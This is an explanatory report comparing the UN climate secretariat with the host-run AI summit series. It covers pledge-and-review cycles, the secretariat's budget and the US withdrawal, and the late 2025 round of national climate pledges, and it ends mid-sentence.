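# Permanent climate institutions and rotating AI summit hosts: what keeps voluntary pledge cycles going

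## What a pledge cycle is and what a permanent home does for it

Pledge-and-review is a method of cooperation in which participants choose their own promises and submit them to periodic review by one another or by an outside body. Governments use it where no higher authority can impose obligations on them. The best-known example is the Paris Agreement of 2015, the climate treaty under which almost every country files a plan for its own emissions. A pledge cycle is one full round of this process, consisting of a promise, a report, a review, and a renewed promise by a known date. Some pledge cycles have a permanent home, a body with its own mandate, staff and money that runs the cycle regardless of who hosts the next meeting. UN climate diplomacy has such a body, but the government summits on artificial intelligence (AI), which began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, do not.

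Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, negotiators bargained over emission targets for industrialised countries and wrote the results into the treaty. The United States refused to ratify it, and Canada missed its target by a wide margin and then withdrew. Keohane and Oppenheimer (2016), in *Paris*, partly blame precise targets that were set by international bargaining with little input from domestic politics. Under the Paris Agreement, each country instead decided at home what to offer and brought it to the talks. Harstad (2023), in *International Climate Action*, quotes a New Yorker comparison of this approach to a potluck dinner, to which guests bring what they can.

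Pledge-and-review gets many governments to take part. By mid-December 2015 governments had sent in 160 plans, which covered 187 countries and about 95 per cent of global emissions, and Keohane and Oppenheimer remark that not sending one would have been embarrassing. In the version of Harstad's bargaining theory that Harvard's Belfer Center published, the method's main benefit is also a larger coalition, so it suits problems with many potential participants.

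The drawback of this method is that the obligation is weak. Each party to the Paris Agreement must prepare, communicate and maintain successive nationally determined contributions (NDCs, the official name for the climate pledges) "that it intends to achieve". It must also pursue domestic measures with that aim, but it has no binding duty to succeed. Keohane and Oppenheimer therefore think that the method can work only if everyone expects pledges to be upgraded regularly and can see whether others keep theirs. Falkner (2016) likewise argues that success depends on whether the reviews, and the "ratchet" by which later pledges go further than earlier ones, create enough international and domestic pressure.

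### One pledge through a full cycle

Imagine a country that emitted 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2005 and emits 80 million today. Its prime minister announces at a summit that the country will cut emissions by 30 per cent by 2035.

The announcement has a target year, but a written plan has to follow, and the first risk is that no one has set a due date for it. Without one, the ministry can delay the plan through an election and a change of minister without breaking its word. Someone also has to receive the plan, date it, publish it and notice if it doesn't arrive. If the plan exists only as a press release on the ministry's website, the next government can change or delete it.

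The next step is to compare pledges. Thirty per cent below the 2005 level would leave 70 million tonnes, while thirty per cent below today's level would leave 56 million. If the ministry measures instead against a forecast of 110 million tonnes for 2035, the same "30 per cent" allows 77 million, barely below today's level. The choice of base year mattered at Kyoto, where 1990 suited the European Union because its baseline then included East Germany's heavy emissions. For the first Paris plans, each government chose its own format and level of detail, which made the plans easy to file but hard to compare. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, describe the purpose of a review as showing whether similar countries make comparable pledges, whether the pledges together would reach the global goal, and whether countries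 then deliver.

A few years later, the imaginary country reports emissions of 78 million tonnes, which is far from meeting the pledge on all but the most generous reading. If a new pledge is due the following year, the minister will have to explain the gap to other governments and the press at home, and then either promise more or visibly promise less. If there is no next round, the government files the report away and the pledge lapses without anyone withdrawing it.

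### Both series change hosts

The climate conferences change hosts, as the AI summits do, but they keep the same staff, rules and list of members. Each is a Conference of the Parties (COP) to the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), a 1992 treaty, and hosting normally rotates among the five UN regional groups. According to the UNFCCC's *How COPs are organized*, the host government supplies the premises, equipment, translation and outer security. A president, usually from the host country, chairs the session and works for consensus, and may not act as a national delegate at the same time. An elected Bureau of 11 members from all the regional groups advises the president and the secretariat, according to the UNFCCC's *Bureau of the COP, CMP, and CMA*. The secretariat, the standing staff in Bonn, manages the negotiations and the documents.

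In the AI series most of this changes with the host. Before the Paris summit, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, found that governments picked the next host ad hoc, and that the host then set the agenda and decided whom to invite. Britain invited 28 participants to Bletchley Park, the same 28 took part in Seoul, and France expected more than 90 countries. They credit this freedom with some of the early success, since heads of government have a reason to work for an event they can shape. They also note that countries normally sign a treaty, set up an organisation and let its secretariat convene the meetings, as they did for climate. The AI summits came first, so any secretariat would have to grow out of them.

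A permanent home does not solve every problem with rotating hosts. According to Breakthrough Energy's *How United Nations climate conferences work*, a group of climate leaders and scientists asked in an open letter in November 2024 for stricter criteria for choosing COP presidencies, so that hosts would serve the treaty's goals rather than other interests.

| Date | Meeting | Host | Main product |
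|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | United Kingdom | Bletchley Declaration on advanced AI |
| November–December 2023 | COP28, Dubai | United Arab Emirates | Commitment to transition away from fossil fuels |
| May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, from 16 companies at first |
| November 2024 | COP29, Baku | Azerbaijan | New goal for climate finance |
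| February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | France | Joint statement on inclusive and sustainable AI |
| November 2025 | COP30, Belém | Brazil | Call to at least triple finance for adapting to climate change by 2035 |
| February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | India | Talks and an expo on seven themes; no binding agreement |
| November 2026 | COP31, Antalya | Türkiye, with Australia leading the negotiations | Decisions on separate agenda items; no overarching text |
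| June 2027 (due) | AI summit, Geneva | Switzerland | |
| November 2027 (due) | COP32, Addis Ababa | Ethiopia | |

The most recent meetings in both series show how little a summit can produce. In Antalya, governments could not agree on a cover decision, the overarching political text that a COP presidency may seek in addition to decisions on single agenda items. The dispute centred on whether to repeat the Dubai commitment on fossil fuels, according to the Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). Governments did agree on 36 agenda items, by the presidency's count in Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. Safety and security once defined the AI agenda, but by the week of the New Delhi summit they were competing with promises to speed up the technology and spread it more widely,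 according to Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026).

### Pledges by states and pledges by companies

The two series also differ in who makes the promises. States make climate pledges under a treaty. Governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, but the most specific promises in the AI series, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (or Seoul commitments), came from companies that volunteered. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies on which severe risks they will test for and what they will do at set thresholds.

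The Paris Agreement requires each state to file a pledge, however weak, so a state that files nothing breaches the treaty. A company that signed in Seoul and then published nothing would have broken a promise but not a treaty. States that make climate pledges also set the dates, rules and budget of the review through the COP. In the AI series, companies make the pledges but governments control the meetings, so a secretariat that governments set up could ask companies for reports but could not require them without a law.

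Unlike states, companies are subject to governments that can turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty. Velasco and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has already built on commitments from the summits. An AI pledge might therefore last beyond its own cycle by becoming law, a route that hardly exists for an NDC at the international level.

### Seven functions

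For a pledge to reach its second round, someone has to set the next date, choose the next host, carry unfinished business forward, keep a public register, define a common format, add up or assess the pledges, and pay staff between meetings. These functions are a checklist for any pledge cycle, whether or not it has a permanent home.

The climate talks rest partly on rules that the parties have never formally adopted. At every conference, governments agree to keep applying the draft rules in the UNFCCC's *Adoption of the Rules of Procedure* (1996), except the one on voting. Under rule 4, the parties meet once a year unless they decide otherwise, and each session sets the date of the next. COP32 is accordingly scheduled for 8–19 November 2027. The AI summits have met repeatedly without any such rule, and Velasco and colleagues counted this regularity among the series' strengths. Yet the gaps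 between summits have grown each time, from about six months to nine, then twelve, and to sixteen if Geneva goes ahead in June 2027.

A regional group proposes a host country, the COP accepts the offer, and the secretariat sends a mission to check that the country can handle the conference. If no country offers, the conference goes to Bonn. COP23 met there in 2017 for logistical reasons, with Fiji presiding. When COP25 had to leave Chile at short notice in 2019, it moved to Madrid and Chile kept the presidency. An AI summit that lost its host would have no default site and no staff to arrange another.

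Under rule 16, any item that a session fails to complete goes onto the next session's agenda automatically, unless the parties decide otherwise. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, name three items carried over from Antalya this way, including guidance on the features of NDCs. The rule keeps a dispute on the agenda but doesn't settle it. The rules of procedure themselves are still unsettled, although the secretariat invited governments to adopt them in 1996. Still, a future president cannot drop an awkward subject simply by leaving it off the agenda, as an AI summit host can.

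Without a register of pledges, outsiders cannot tell a late pledge from a missing one. The UNFCCC secretariat receives, translates, publishes and preserves the climate conference documents. *The AI Action Summit and beyond*, a commentary published on the OECD's AI policy website just before the Paris summit, noted that the AI summits had no central host institution and proposed a shared platform for recording discussions, decisions and action points.

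Competent staff can't establish a common format for pledges unless someone has the authority to tell participants what to include. In the climate talks the parties hold that authority, but they seem reluctant to use it, since they carried over the item on NDC features from Antalya. A permanent home can therefore exist for decades without fully establishing a common format.

Adding up all the pledges is easier than assessing a single country, because a total embarrasses no particular government. Falkner cites the UNFCCC secretariat's calculation, made before the Paris conference, that the plans then on file would lead to 2.7°C of warming even if every government carried them out in full. *Beyond Pledge and Review* describes three parts to the review under the Paris Agreement: tracking of how each country implements its NDC, a global stocktake of collective progress, and a compliance committee.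 The stocktake takes place every five years and began in 2023. Keohane and Oppenheimer were scathing about the treaty's article on transparency, which left the procedures to a later decision.

All of this work requires staff between summits. Rule 28 makes the head of the secretariat responsible for providing staff and services "within available resources", so a shortfall in contributions can weaken every other function at once. In the AI summit series, each host pays for its own summit, and its officials then move on to other work.

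Velasco and colleagues distinguish three levels of organisation. In a host-run series, the government holding the next meeting does most of the organising, sometimes with help from the previous and following hosts (a troika). A small continuing team keeps the records from one summit to the next, while the host still shapes the agenda. An independent secretariat has its own mandate, staff and budget, and no single host controls it. The AI series has run at the first level and the UNFCCC at the third, but the level alone does not determine which functions get done. Hosts in a troika can agree on dates years ahead, and the UNFCCC secretariat cannot impose a format on the governments it serves.

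## The UNFCCC secretariat: duties, money and the loss of the United States

Article 8 of the 1992 Convention establishes the climate secretariat and lists its duties. The staff arrange the sessions of the COP and its subsidiary bodies, compile and pass on the reports that governments submit, help countries (especially developing ones) prepare those reports on request, coordinate with other international secretariats, and do whatever else the COP decides. Under Article 17 of the Paris Agreement, the same staff serve that treaty too. They work in Bonn, and the German government, as host, pays EUR 766,938 a year into their core budget on top of its ordinary share. Governments would have to amend the Convention to abolish the secretariat, but it is much easier for them to withhold money from it.

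### Duties and limits

The last item in Article 8 is open-ended, and governments use it freely. At the 2025 meetings, mostly at COP30 in Belém, they gave the staff several dozen new tasks, according to UNFCCC's *Work programme of the secretariat for the biennium 2026–2027* (2026). These tasks include a two-year programme on climate finance, a yearly dialogue on the side effects of climate policies, workshops at which governments compare how they prepare their NDCs, and an Arabic version of the website. The staff also keep the public register of NDCs and add up the pledges every year.

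None of these tasks allows the staff to tell a government that its pledge is too weak. UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025) presents its findings "for all those Parties taken together". The staff organise expert reviews of national reports and train the reviewers, but the transparency rules that governments adopted in Katowice in 2018 forbid reviewers to assess whether an NDC is adequate. In 2024 and 2025 the secretariat's lawyers prepared more than 250 notifications and letters to governments for the Paris Agreement's compliance committee, according to UNFCCC's *Budget performance for the biennium 2024–2025 as at 31 December 2025* (2026). The lawyers act for the committee, whose members the parties elect, and cannot themselves find a country at fault.

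Governments also closely control the organisation's internal affairs. UNFCCC's *Administrative, financial and institutional matters* (2025), the budget decision they negotiated in Bonn in June 2025, fixes the number of posts funded by the core budget. It lets the Executive Secretary, who heads the secretariat, move no more than 15 per cent of planned spending between divisions. It also contains more than one reminder that the secretariat's documents do not necessarily represent the parties' views.

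Within these limits, the secretariat has a lot to do between COPs. It had 457 people on contract at the end of 2025. Every June its staff run about ten days of talks in Bonn for the two subsidiary bodies, one on implementation and one on scientific and technological advice, where negotiators prepare texts for the COP. Both bodies meet again alongside the COP. During 2025 the staff supported ten meetings of the Bureau, met the chairs of the subsidiary bodies every week, and met the COP presidencies every two weeks. Over two years they also processed 249 nominations to committees, assessed 829 applications from organisations that wanted to observe the talks, and helped draft and negotiate 331 legal agreements, including the host country agreements for Baku and Belém.

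Much of this work allows hosts to rotate. While Azerbaijan and Brazil were running their conferences, secretariat staff were already planning for Antalya and Addis Ababa and training the presidency teams. Each host also pays the secretariat for its part in the conference, with budgets of EUR 5.3 million for Baku and EUR 6.1 million for Belém. Climate hosts therefore pay for experienced help that AI summit hosts have to assemble themselves.

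### Straitjacket or orchestrator

Political scientists disagree about how much influence a secretariat can have. Busch (2009), in *The Climate Secretariat*, described its staff as making a living in a "straitjacket". He found them careful to stay neutral with negotiators and reluctant to put forward proposals of their own. He attributed this to the high stakes of emission cuts, which affect energy supply and economic growth. Governments disagree sharply about the cuts and would quickly lose trust in a secretariat that seemed to take sides. On this account, the staff are competent and useful but do little to change what governments decide.

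Hickmann, Widerberg and colleagues (2021) argued in *The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change Secretariat as an orchestrator in global climate policymaking* that the constraints on the secretariat had loosened. They examined three projects in which it dealt with cities, companies and campaign groups: Momentum for Change, which publicised successful climate schemes; the Lima–Paris Action Agenda, which gathered promises from bodies other than national governments before the Paris conference; and NAZCA, an online portal that records such promises. They use "orchestrator" to mean an organisation that has no authority over these groups but encourages and connects them, partly in the hope of putting pressure on governments.

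The two accounts conflict less than their labels suggest, because Busch looked mainly at the secretariat's relations with governments, and Hickmann and colleagues at its relations with everyone else. The budget papers support Busch on one point, however, because they show that governments have tolerated the orchestrating work without agreeing to pay for it. Governments sort the secretariat's activities into four categories, from essential to merely complementary, and the 2025 decision put most of the portal's funding needs in the complementary category, which depends on donations. By 30 June 2026 the portal had received 14 per cent of the EUR 6.7 million planned for 2026–27, according to a UNFCCC (2026) funding update. This lack of agreed funding matters for AI because the portal is the climate system's closest equivalent to a register of company pledges.

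### The core budget and who pays it

The core budget for 2026–27 is EUR 81.5 million, or EUR 40.8 million a year. It rose by 10 per cent from the previous two years, and the number of posts it supports went from 181 to 201. The secretariat had asked for a 24.4 per cent increase. An opinion piece in Daily Maverick (2025), by a writer who attended the negotiations in Bonn, said the approved budget would fund 74 per cent of the core work, compared with 84 per cent under the full request. The largest budget line, EUR 15.7 million over the two years, goes to the division that handles countries' reports and the reviews of them.

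Each party's share follows the scale the UN uses for its own budget, which depends largely on national income, with a small adjustment because the European Union also pays. The shares are very unequal. The list of contributions from UNFCCC (2026) shows which parties had paid by mid-2026, six months after the money was due.

| Party | Share under the Convention, 2026–27 | Due for 2026 (EUR) | Total unpaid at 30 June 2026, all years (EUR) |
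|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 21.447% | 8,461,497 | 15,425,885 |
| China | 19.501% | 7,912,075 | 9,744,930 |
| Japan | 6.756% | 2,740,986 | 0 |
| Germany | 5.549% | 2,251,335 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 3.891% | 1,578,539 | 0 |
| France | 3.761% | 1,525,934 | 0 |
| Tuvalu | 0.001% | 403 | 403 |

Governments together owed EUR 38.1 million. The United States owed two-fifths of this, made up of EUR 7.0 million from earlier years and its whole contribution for 2026. China owed another quarter of the total. Both countries were paying late before the present US administration's quarrel with the UN. In October 2024, while Joe Biden was still president, The Japan Times (2024) reported that neither had met its obligations for the year. The 2025 budget decision only "strongly urges" late payers to settle without further delay.

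In 2024–25 the core budget covered EUR 73.9 million of the EUR 227.2 million the secretariat spent. Voluntary contributions to projects covered EUR 94.8 million, and most of the rest came from carbon-market funds, host governments and a fund that brings delegates from poorer countries to the talks. Voluntary money gives the Executive Secretary more freedom, because he approves the project budgets. It is also unreliable, because donors choose what to support and often restrict their money to specific uses.

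Donor funding is uneven. By the end of June 2026, a group of projects on regional cooperation, carbon pricing and capacity-building had 164 per cent of its two-year budget, though some of the money was for 2028 and beyond. Support for the compliance committee and related legal work had 17 per cent, the technical reviews of national reports had 37 per cent, and a training scheme for negotiators had nothing. Reviewing pledges is one of the main reasons to have a permanent institution, yet governments rely on donors to fund much of this work, and donors seem to prefer funding other projects.

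### The two American withdrawals

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. It withdrew during Donald Trump's first term and rejoined under the Biden administration on 19 February 2021, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. Trump gave notice again within days of returning to office. The United Nations' formal record, *United States of America* (2025), dates that notice to 27 January 2025 and the withdrawal to 27 January 2026, after the one-year wait the treaty requires.

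This left the United States in the Convention. It no longer had to maintain an NDC, but it kept its seat at the COP and its share of the core budget. In practice it had already stopped taking part, and it sent no delegation to Belém, as Scientific American reported.

The second departure began with an order of 4 February 2025 to review US membership of all international organisations and treaties. On 7 January 2026 Trump signed a memorandum directing withdrawal from 66 of them, including the Convention and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, according to the World Resources Institute's *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC* (2026). Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* noted that no country had ever before announced that it would leave the Convention.

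After the memorandum, the US government still had to notify the UN of its withdrawal. It did so on 27 February 2026, and the withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). The United States was therefore still a party to the Convention during COP31 in Antalya, though no longer to the Paris Agreement. Its contribution for 2027 falls due on 1 January, eight weeks before it leaves, but it seems unlikely to pay, having paid nothing towards 2026 by the middle of that year.

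Leaving the Convention has larger consequences than leaving the Paris Agreement. Moustafa Bayoumi of the Anwar Gargash Diplomatic Academy in Abu Dhabi, interviewed in *Donald Trump's move to quit UN climate treaty risks funding gaps* (Dennehy, 2026), said that the United States would be unable to take part in any negotiations under the Convention. It could still send observers, as any UN member that is not a party may. Only parties to the Convention can join the Paris Agreement, so a future president who wanted to rejoin Paris would have to re-enter the Convention first. The Senate approved the Convention in 1992, and American lawyers disagree on whether that vote would still be enough.

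### How the secretariat covered the gap

By June 2025 Bloomberg Philanthropies, the foundation of former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg, had pledged to cover the US contribution, according to a Reuters report in Tuoi Tre News. In 2026 the secretariat reported that it had put EUR 6.9 million from a non-government donor towards tasks that the core budget should have paid for. It attributed this to the high level of unpaid contributions and the income it expected to lose when a party left the Convention. It did not name the donor, so it is unclear whether the money came from Bloomberg Philanthropies.

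The secretariat books spending from the EUR 6.9 million donation under its voluntary fund, not its core budget, and spends that much less from the core to preserve cash. It can commit only money it holds, and its reserve is about EUR 3.4 million, or one month's costs. The unpaid US contribution for 2026 is two and a half times that reserve. The donation covers about four-fifths of the contribution but does not reduce the US debt.

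This help and some money left over from earlier years have kept the secretariat going. By the end of June 2026 it had 67 per cent of the core funds it needed for the year. It held the June session in Bonn as planned and then served COP31. The two-year outlook is tighter. If every other government pays in full and the United States pays nothing, the core budget for 2026–27 will have about EUR 65 million, or EUR 71 million with the donation. Both are less than the EUR 74.1 million that governments approved for the previous two years, so the 10 per cent increase that negotiators argued over for days in Bonn would be lost.

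### Lost capacity

The secretariat's own report on 2024–25 describes the effects of the shortages. Agendas, reports and briefing papers came out late. Staff had less time to mediate between negotiators in person and gave newly appointed chairs only limited preparation. One legal team was missing a quarter of its staff. The secretariat dropped planned courses on negotiation, turned down requests to cooperate on ocean issues, and did not approve a project for regional climate weeks, which are meetings held outside the COP. In August 2025 the body that supervises the Paris Agreement's new carbon market cut back to what it called minimal operational capacity because of the secretariat's finances.

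The secretariat attributes these cuts to a general lack of resources. Some of them result from weak voluntary funding and the habit of adding tasks without adding money, and would probably have happened under any US president. At the end of 2025, staff filled 454 of 663 budgeted posts. Almost all the vacancies were outside the core budget. Governments' regular contributions supported 171 of 181 planned posts, while voluntary project money supported only 102 of 240. The 2025 budget decision does link unpaid contributions to "difficulties with cash flow" and to the secretariat's ability to carry out its work, and the United States is now the largest debtor.

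The pattern of the cuts suggests that a permanent institution protects its calendar and records first. Sessions take place, the register stays open, and the core staff keep their jobs. The cuts fall on preparation, training and quiet mediation, whose effects are hard to measure. First-time presidencies rely most on this kind of help, and rotating the host produces one almost every year, though that does not justify blaming late briefing papers for the failed cover decision in Antalya.

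So far the secretariat has coped with a member not paying, which is easier than losing a member permanently. Unpaid contributions remain a debt that a later government might settle, but it might not do so after a withdrawal. Once the United States is no longer on the scale of contributions, the remaining parties will have to pay about 27 per cent more each to keep the core budget the same size, find donors every year, or accept a smaller secretariat. China will then be the largest contributor, and by 30 June 2026 it had paid nothing towards its contribution for that year.

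## The 2025 round of national climate pledges: a missed deadline and a late recovery

In 2025 the parties to the Paris Agreement had to file their third set of national climate pledges (NDCs), with targets for 2035. Only about one in 15 met the February deadline. By 18 November 2026, in the second week of COP31, 167 of the remaining 194 parties had filed. No one could fine or suspend a government for filing late, so the round is useful for judging how much a fixed timetable and a standing staff can achieve without penalties.

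### The timetable

Article 4.9 of the Paris Agreement requires each party to communicate an NDC every five years but doesn't name a month. Governments set the timing in a separate decision at the Paris conference (decision 1/CP.21, paragraph 25). NDCs are due at least 9 to 12 months before the relevant session of the CMA, the meeting of the parties to the Paris Agreement, held during the COP. COP30 opened in Belém on 10 November 2025, so NDCs were due by 10 February that year.

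The months in between give the secretariat time to add up the plans in its register and publish a synthesis report, so that governments know the total before they meet. UNFCCC's *Nationally Determined Contributions Synthesis Report* (2025) traces the yearly updates to a later decision (1/CMA.3, paragraph 30), in which governments asked for one at every CMA session, whether or not new plans are due. A plan that arrives too late for one edition therefore goes into the next.

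Governments have also tried to make the plans cover the same period. The pledges they brought to Paris ended in either 2025 or 2030, which made them awkward to add up. The rules on common time frames (decision 6/CMA.3) encourage but do not require parties to file plans in 2025 that end in 2035. The vast majority of the new plans have a 2035 target, according to the IEA's *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions* (2026).

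The global stocktake connects one round to the next. Governments finished the first one in Dubai in 2023, early enough to influence the 2025 plans, and used it to confirm the February deadline. They also encouraged each other to set targets that cover the whole economy and all greenhouse gases and are consistent with limiting warming to 1.5°C. Of the 64 parties in the UNFCCC synthesis of October 2025, 89 per cent had economy-wide targets, up from 81 per cent in their previous plans. Of the same parties, 88 per cent said the stocktake had informed their plans, and 80 per cent explained how. Most of them mentioned stronger emission cuts, while only a third mentioned finance and other support.

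These figures show that governments read the stocktake and felt they should refer to it. They are weaker evidence of its influence, because a government that had already chosen its target could still cite it. The Paris Agreement also requires each new NDC to go further than the last and to reflect the party's "highest possible ambition", but each government judges for itself whether its plan does so.

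### From 13 parties to 167

News outlets gave at least four figures for how many parties met the deadline, and the best is 13 of 195. It comes from Dunne's (2025) analysis for Carbon Brief, *95% of countries miss UN deadline to submit 2035 climate pledges*, which she updated on the evening of 10 February. Agence France-Presse counted 10 from a UN database, in a report The Frontier Post ran as *Almost all nations miss UN deadline for new climate targets*. Dunne's list contains all ten of those countries plus the Marshall Islands, Singapore and Zimbabwe. BOOM's *Climate Commitments Fall Short as Nations Miss Key Deadline* reported 12. Hindustan Times' *Cause and effect* gave 15, from the ClimateWatch database, but that figure includes parties that submitted after the deadline.

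Those 13 parties produced about 17 per cent of global emissions, with the United States accounting for roughly 11 percentage points. The Biden administration had filed the American plan in December 2024, weeks before Donald Trump gave notice of withdrawal. So the countries that had filed on time and still intended to take part produced only about 6 per cent of global emissions.

Late pledges are normal in this system. Dunne notes that only five countries met the equivalent deadline in February 2020. She mentions the Covid-19 pandemic, but most lockdowns began after that date, so the pandemic is a better explanation for the later delays in that round than for the missed deadline.

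Four days before the February 2025 deadline, the UN climate chief, Simon Stiell, accepted in a speech in Brazil that most plans would be late. He said taking more time made sense, but his staff needed the plans by September to include them in the synthesis report. Jennifer Bansard, a climate policy expert, also told the Hindustan Times that who filed by September mattered more than who had missed the February deadline. In effect, the secretariat's drafting schedule replaced the deadline governments had set for themselves.

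By the September cut-off, 64 parties had filed plans covering about 30 per cent of global emissions. The secretariat warned in its report that it could not draw wide-ranging global conclusions from so few plans. Another 49 parties, including China and the European Union, filed in the next 40 days, and the secretariat issued a short update covering 113 parties on the day COP30 opened. By the end of the year, 128 parties had filed, according to the UN Development Programme.

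| Date | Parties with a new NDC | Share of global emissions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2025 | 13 | about 17% | Dunne |
| 30 September 2025 | 64 | about 30% | UNFCCC |
| 9 November 2025 | 113 | 69% | UNFCCC |
| 31 December 2025 | 128 | about 78% | UNDP |

The count kept rising in 2026. The secretariat's next synthesis, with a cut-off of 31 August, covered 154 parties and around 70 per cent of emissions, according to WAM's *UN Climate Change reports show Paris Agreement supporting whole-of-economy approaches* (2026). More parties had filed than in December, but the share was lower than UNDP's figure for that month because the United States had left the agreement and no longer counted. UNDP also used different emissions data. The figure of 167 parties comes from a draft text at COP31, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026). Governments never adopted the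 text, but the dispute over it was not about this number.

### Why September and November

UNDP's monthly figures show that governments made 128 filings in the 14 months from November 2024 to December 2025. They made 11 in February 2025, 32 in September and 53 in November. September and November together account for 85 filings, about two thirds of the total. At an even pace, governments would have made about 18 in any two months.

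The European Union's joint plan inflates the November figure. The EU and its 27 member states are separate parties to the Paris Agreement, so the plan counts as 28 filings. Counting documents instead of parties lowers the year's total from 128 to 101 and November's from 53 to 26. September and November then account for 58 of the 101 documents, or 57 per cent, which is still four times as many as an even pace would have produced.

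The filings came in two bursts, one in September, the month of the secretariat's cut-off, and the other in November, the month of the COP. October and December together brought only about 11. This pattern suggests that the two dates influenced when governments filed. If governments had simply needed until autumn to write their plans, the filings should have been spread over the season. The formal deadline in February had much less effect than the informal one in September.

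The UN Secretary-General's climate summit in New York in late September is a second possible cause of that month's burst. E3G's *NDCs*, a commentary from the climate think tank, describes how around 100 countries reaffirmed their commitment to the Paris Agreement there. President Xi Jinping announced China's 2035 target that month, but China didn't file the plan until after the secretariat's cut-off. A summit gives leaders an audience for such announcements, which a drafting deadline, mostly of interest to officials, does not. The summit and the deadline were both fixed dates on the UN calendar, and the monthly totals can't separate their effects.

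Governments mostly gave domestic reasons for the delay. EU officials told reporters that the bloc's legislative process made the February date "basically impossible". Australia waited until after its May election. Indian officials said they were in no hurry and that their plan would reflect their disappointment with the finance deal at COP29. Evans Njewa, a Malawian diplomat who chaired the group of least developed countries, said many poorer governments lacked the money and expertise to write a plan for their whole economy.

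The EU shows how domestic politics and the international calendar can both affect when a pledge arrives. Its member states were arguing over a climate target for 2040, and the 2035 figure depended on the result. When the cut-off came, the EU could offer only a "statement of intent", with a range of 66.25 to 72.5 per cent below 1990 levels. In late October, Germany, France and Hungary had still not agreed, according to Hindustan Times' *UN says updated NDCs show progression* (2025). Ministers reached agreement in the first week of November, just before COP30 opened. The dispute explains why the EU missed both the February and September deadlines, and the approaching conference probably explains why ministers settled it that week.

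E3G also argues that the EU's hesitation led to a "cascade" of delays among other large emitters, including China and India. That is possible, but the timing only weakly supports it. China announced its target about six weeks before the EU agreed on one, so it was evidently not waiting for the EU's final target.

More than 50 parties that UNDP had expected to file pledges at COP30 delayed until 2026, for what UNDP called political and operational reasons. India was waiting for cabinet approval in October 2025 and did not file until the following spring or summer. A conference seems to hurry governments that have a plan nearly ready and would be embarrassed to arrive without it, but it can do little when a ministry has no draft or a cabinet is willing to be late.

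Late filing also shortened the time governments had to review each other's plans, which the final count does not show. The timetable is supposed to give them at least nine months. They had less than six weeks for the plans of the 49 parties that filed between the cut-off and the conference, including China and the EU, and only a few days for the EU's. E3G argues that the informal extension weakened accountability and reduced the pressure on major emitters, because governments never had a chance to discuss the plans together. Linda Kalcher of the think tank Strategic Perspectives was more lenient in February, saying that it was sometimes better to improve a plan than to rush out a weaker one. Later estimates of what the plans achieve give little sign that the extra months made them stronger.

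### Pursuing the late parties

After COP30, the job of pursuing the missing plans fell to the Paris Agreement's compliance committee. In UNFCCC's *Message to Parties to the Paris Agreement* (2026), the committee reiterated its concern about the large number of plans still missing on 27 March, more than a year after the deadline. By its July meeting, 149 parties had filed plans, according to UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026), leaving 45 that had not. The 45 included Egypt, Vietnam, Argentina and the Philippines, all among the world's 40 largest emitters, according to *45 länder saknar fortfarande nya klimatplaner* (2026) in the Swedish trade magazine Miljö & Utveckling. Sudan had stopped preparing its plan because of the civil war.

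Twelve of the 45 had not answered the committee's repeated questions about why they were late. In September the committee decided to name those that persistently failed to reply. Its annual report named the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Senegal and North Korea, according to UA.News' *Paris Agreement Committee names three countries without NDCs*. These three had filed neither an NDC nor a progress report and had never replied. The committee said it named them to encourage them to engage, and it invited them to a meeting in early 2027.

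It is hard to know how much the committee's letters achieved. Excluding the United States, 27 parties filed in the first eight months of 2026, about three a month. Another 13 filed between the end of August and 18 November, about five a month. The letters could explain the increase, but the approach of COP31 could explain it equally well, and some governments would have filed without either.

The effect of practical help is equally hard to assess. UN agencies helped 107 countries prepare plans, and UNDP, which led the work, says this improved the plans' quality. By the end of 2025, 61 of the 107 had filed. UNDP does not compare these countries with similar ones that went without help, and those that asked for help may have been the ones that would have struggled most without it.

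Still, the committee and the agencies were working on the 2025 round long after Brazil's conference ended. A government that hosts a single summit has little reason to write to Sudan or the Democratic Republic of the Congo a year later about an overdue pledge.

### What the pledges add up to

The round survived in the sense that most governments eventually filed. Whether it succeeded depends on emissions, and there the results are poor.

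The secretariat's estimates changed as more plans came in. In October 2025 it calculated that global emissions would fall by about 10 per cent by 2035, counting targets that governments had announced but not yet filed. In November it estimated that emissions would fall to 12 per cent below 2019 levels, with a range of 7 to 18 per cent. The synthesis report of 27 October 2026 lowered the estimate to 6 per cent, or 9 per cent if governments also carry out the parts of their plans that depend on outside help, according to Business Standard's *Current climate pledges will cut emissions by just 6% by 2035* (2026).

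Much of the drop from 12 to 6 per cent is a correction, so it does not mean that governments weakened their pledges by half. In 2025 the secretariat had to model the missing plans, and it still counted the Biden administration's target. A year later it had more of the actual plans but none from the United States, as The Straits Times' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026) explains. The 12 per cent cut in the November update also includes emissions from forests and other land use, and without them the cut was only 7 per cent.

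The temperature goals require far more. Using estimates from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the secretariat compared the plans with a cut of about 60 per cent from 2019 levels by 2035 for 1.5°C, and 37 per cent for staying below 2°C. The November update implies that global emissions in 2019 were about 55.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. On that base, the gap looks roughly like this:

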